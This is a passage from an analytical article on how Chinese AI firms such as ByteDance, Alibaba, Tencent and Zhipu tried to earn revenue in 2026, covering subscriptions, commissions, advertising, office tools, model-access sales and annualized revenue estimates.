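If Doubao matched ChatGPT's 5% share of paying users, the cheapest plan would bring in 14 billion yuan a year, more than the low estimate of its inference bill. But ChatGPT's share may be lower than the table suggests. TMTPost puts it at 1.55% of monthly users, though that count may include only the Plus plan.

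MiniMax is the only Chinese company in the table with detailed public accounts for its apps. In the first nine months of 2025, 1.77 million of its 27.6 million monthly users paid, yet MiniMax kept only 4.7% of its app revenue after direct costs such as computing, compared with 69.4% of its revenue from developers and businesses.

MiniMax is an imperfect comparison for Doubao, however. Its apps make videos or provide virtual companions, and it earned 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China, according to Fortune. Doubao's users are mostly in China, where 68 yuan is a larger share of a typical income than it would be in the United States, and where several good assistants are free.

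### Shopping commissions and advertising

Alibaba has kept Qwen free and hopes to make money from what people buy through it. In May 2026 it finished connecting the assistant to its main shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall. Customers can now choose and order goods in the chat, and the Taobao app also has a Qwen shopping assistant. Alibaba has released the number of orders and customers, but not the commission it earns on the orders.

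The only available figure for commissions is that Doubao was earning less than 1 million yuan a day from them in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping. That is less than one hundredth of a yuan for each of its roughly 140 million daily users. Over a year it would be at most 365 million yuan, about an eighth of what the hypothetical 1% of subscribers would pay.

AI apps have carried advertising for longer, though on a smaller scale. Advertisements in Talkie, MiniMax's companion app, supplied 20.9% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but that was not enough to raise the apps' thin margin.

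ByteDance earns far more from the advertising that its models help bring to its other platforms, such as Douyin. Its video model, Seedance, has made it cheap to produce micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes that people watch on their phones. Producers released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95% of them AI-generated, compared with some 33,000 in all of 2025. Producers advertise them on Douyin to find an audience. According to an industry insider cited by Epoch AI, such spending on ByteDance's platforms peaked at about 120 million yuan a day.

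Even as a one-day peak, that is more than 100 times what Doubao was earning. But some of it probably replaced other advertising. *Better Models Aren't Enough* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Kenneth Fong, head of China internet research at the bank UBS, pointed out that people's time on their phones is hardly growing. Many cheap dramas compete for the same hours. This income also depends little on the free assistant, since ByteDance could sell Seedance to producers without giving Doubao away.

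### The move to office tools

By the summer of 2026 the large companies had turned to people who use AI at work. An assistant that finishes a spreadsheet or a sales report saves time that an employer already pays for, so its value is easier to see than the value of a chat about dinner. Semafor described the contest for users in April and later reported that the same companies were looking to business customers for profit.

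ByteDance reorganised first. In July it began folding Lark, its workplace app for messages, documents and meetings, into Doubao and its cloud unit (Stanciuc, 2026, *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*). On 25 August it launched Doubao Work, which can split a job into steps, carry them out in Lark and, with permission, operate other programs on the user's computer. Tencent put its remote-control assistant, QClaw, under the same management as WorkBuddy, and Alibaba merged three workplace tools into Qwen Office.

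There were good reasons to doubt this would work. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist of the business software company AInnovation, told Yicai Global that Chinese companies were not yet fully in the habit of paying for online software. They buy technology to cut costs, Zhang said, and an AI tool can do that only if it fits the way each company works.

Early results were better than those doubts suggested. WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users in early November and Doubao Work more than 8 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said WorkBuddy's annualized revenue had passed $500 million, twice that of Tencent Meeting, a seven-year-old video-call service. Doubao Work passed 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in annual recurring revenue from businesses within three months.

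These products earn far more per user than the free apps. WorkBuddy's figure comes to about $50 a year per daily user, while Doubao's income in the first half of the year was running at less than 40 US cents.

### How to read annualized revenue

Tencent calculated WorkBuddy's annualized revenue of $500 million by scaling up the latest seven days of sales to a full year, so the app sold about $9.6 million in that week. Tencent has not earned $500 million from WorkBuddy, and it has not published the app's actual revenue for any quarter. Lau said only that third-quarter revenue was more than five times second-quarter revenue.

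A single good week can distort annualized revenue. Suppose an app sells $4 million a week for 12 weeks, then runs a promotion that raises sales to $10 million in the thirteenth. Its annualized revenue is $520 million based on that last week, but $232 million based on the whole quarter's sales of $58 million.

Annual plans cause a bigger distortion if a company counts the full payment in the week it arrives. A customer who pays 1,200 yuan for a year would then add 62,400 yuan to the annualized figure. Tencent has not explained how it treats such payments. Annualizing can also understate what a steadily growing product will earn over the next 12 months.

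"Annual recurring revenue" is meant to avoid some of these problems by counting only payments that customers are likely to repeat. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) describes it as a company's recent monthly revenue scaled up to a year. But companies use the term loosely. Doubao Work had been on sale for less than three months when ByteDance announced its figure, so almost no customers on annual contracts could have decided whether to renew.

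None of these measures deducts costs, which matters a great deal for WorkBuddy. It uses more than 100 trillion tokens a day and brings in about $1.4 million a day in sales. Even at 0.28 yuan per million tokens, the low estimate for Doubao, the computing would cost about $4 million a day, three times the sales. Sales would cover that cost only if Tencent paid about 0.09 yuan or less per million tokens. Tencent is therefore probably still subsidising WorkBuddy, although its users may justify the subsidy sooner than Yuanbao's did.

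### Selling access to the models

Businesses also pay to build the models into their own software. ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine, earned about $221 million from this in 2025, 张 reports, and ByteDance recently raised its 2026 target to $4 billion. The 2025 revenue works out to roughly 1.6 yuan per million tokens, if Volcano Engine really supplied half the tokens used on China's public clouds.

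Start-ups have grown as quickly. Zhipu, a Beijing model developer also known as Z.ai, raised its annualized revenue from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Before research and overheads, its margin was still thin, at about 26% of revenue in the first half of the year. In 2025 it lost 4.7 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million yuan.

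Companies that let anyone download their models have trouble collecting what customers spend on them. When Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 Flash model in August, rival hosts began selling access to it within hours. Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hosts, fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

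ByteDance mostly avoids this because it keeps its main models to itself. Alibaba gives many of its models away, but it owns a large cloud business and can charge for the computing and storage that users of any model need. The Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* argues that this is how the main Chinese vendors earn from AI. Alibaba's revenue from AI-related products reached $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Moonshot AI is instead trying to earn money through its licence for Kimi K3, asking large American cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from the model.

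### Why some model prices rose

Chinese AI companies spent 2024 cutting prices. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) says that DeepSeek set off a 92% fall in what developers paid for models that year. In 2026, Zhipu had raised its prices three times by early June, and the cloud businesses of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had raised theirs too. Chen's *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (2026) reports that leading AI companies were also introducing commercial licences by August.

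Demand from programming tools and agents was one cause. They send a model long documents and have it work through many steps, which uses far more tokens than a chat does. Alibaba Cloud's revenue from tokens grew more than 15-fold between the start of the year and July.

Supply did not keep up with demand. Data centre construction had tightened supplies of processors, memory and cooling equipment since August 2025, and the price of some memory chips had more than doubled. The Business Times describes the resulting pricing dilemma. Charging more protects margins and discourages wasteful use of scarce computing, but charging less attracts customers who may later find it inconvenient to leave.

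Not every company raised its prices. DeepSeek permanently cut its rates to a quarter of their former level in the spring. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), adapted from a LatePost article, reports cuts of as much as 99% over the six months to November. Some laboratories now charge more at busy times and less at quiet ones, and at least one charges a premium for its best model. This looks like the end of a period in which everyone competed to be cheapest, rather than a general rise in prices.

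Chinese models are still cheap by international standards. Even after the increases, most leading ones cost $0.04 to $0.50 per standard task, against $2 to $4 for the most capable version of Anthropic's Claude, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, told reporters that businesses are watching their AI bills more closely, which helps cheap models but limits how far their owners can raise prices.

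### The $11 billion estimate

EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts six Chinese companies' yearly AI revenue at $11 billion, including $4 billion for ByteDance. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $105 billion on the same basis. The numbers match those in Epoch AI's report *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* credits that report to Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho and dates it to 6 October.

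The consultancy Rhodium Group had published a similar estimate in September, in *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026). The table gives both estimates in billions of dollars. Accounts of Rhodium's work give different figures for Zhipu, so the amount left for the video company Kuaishou is also a range.

| Company | Epoch AI | Rhodium Group |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
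| Zhipu | 1.8 | 1.6–1.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kuaishou | Not included | 0.2–0.4 |
| **Total** | **11.0** | **10.7** |

Both estimates add up annualized figures, not revenue from a completed year. Rhodium multiplied each company's latest available monthly revenue by 12, using months between March and August (July for ByteDance and August for Alibaba). These gaps matter when revenue is growing fast, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined total rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). The two Chinese totals also only weakly confirm each other, since both probably rely on the same disclosures for the largest companies.

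Reports disagree about what the ByteDance and Alibaba figures include. EconoTimes says they cover cloud computing and other related businesses, while 张 says they mainly cover the sale of model access. Alibaba's accounts support 张, since its AI-related products were earning $1.8 billion a quarter, or more than $7 billion a year, three times the $2.4 billion in the table. ByteDance's $4 billion also matches its 2026 target for selling model access.

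The comparison with the American companies probably leaves out a good deal of Chinese AI income, including the extra advertising on Douyin. A complete count would narrow the gap but not close it, and would show little more income from the free apps. Doubao was earning less than $55 million a year in the first half of 2026. That is less than 1.4% of ByteDance's $4 billion, and may not be included in that figure.

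ByteDance's $4 billion is equal to about a sixth of its first AI budget for the year.

### A detour or a source of customers

One reading of this record is that the companies wasted money attracting users who would not pay, then found their income among businesses that had never needed giveaways such as free tea. Yicai Global takes roughly this view, and says that user conversion fell far short of expectations after the holiday campaigns.

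The cost of the giveaways supports this view, at least for subscriptions. By the end of September, Alibaba had spent about 250 yuan for each daily user Qwen had added since before its vouchers. If 5% of those users subscribed at Doubao's lowest price, Alibaba would have spent 5,000 yuan per subscriber, more than each would pay in six years. Zhipu's growth also supports this view, since the company built a business almost half the size of ByteDance's without a mass-market assistant.

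Alternatively, free use may have brought the paid products their customers. People who already ask Doubao about homework or holidays may trust a work tool with the same name, and a few enthusiasts can persuade an employer to buy it for everyone. The research firm iiMedia says AI office assistants mainly attract individuals, unlike older office software. That makes a popular consumer brand more useful than if every sale began in a purchasing department.

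Tencent is a difficult case for this second view. Yuanbao lost nearly all the daily users it gained at Lunar New Year, yet WorkBuddy has more daily users than Doubao Work. Tencent promoted WorkBuddy through WeChat and let it use other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. WorkBuddy did benefit from free users, but they were WeChat users, most of whom Tencent had gained a decade earlier.

ByteDance's success is harder to interpret because Doubao Work drew on two existing products. Lark already had business customers, and some of the 2 billion yuan may come from companies that would have bought an AI tool from Lark whatever it was called. These companies may also have moved money from an older Lark contract to the new one.

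ByteDance could test whether Doubao leads people to buy Doubao Work by checking how many paying customers used the free app first. A high share would not be enough evidence, because many buyers would have used Doubao anyway. Its 419 million monthly users equal about 30% of China's population, and the proportion among office workers is probably higher. ByteDance could instead compare purchases by similar workers who did and did not use the free app. A better test would be to show an offer for Doubao Work to a random half of Doubao's users and count the extra sales.

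Judging the giveaways would require tracking the people who joined during the Gala and recording how many were paying a year later, how much they paid and how much computing they used. Judging the business contracts would require a similar record that separates new customers from existing Lark and Volcano Engine clients. The first renewals of Doubao Work's annual contracts, due from August 2027, will show whether customers found it worth the price.
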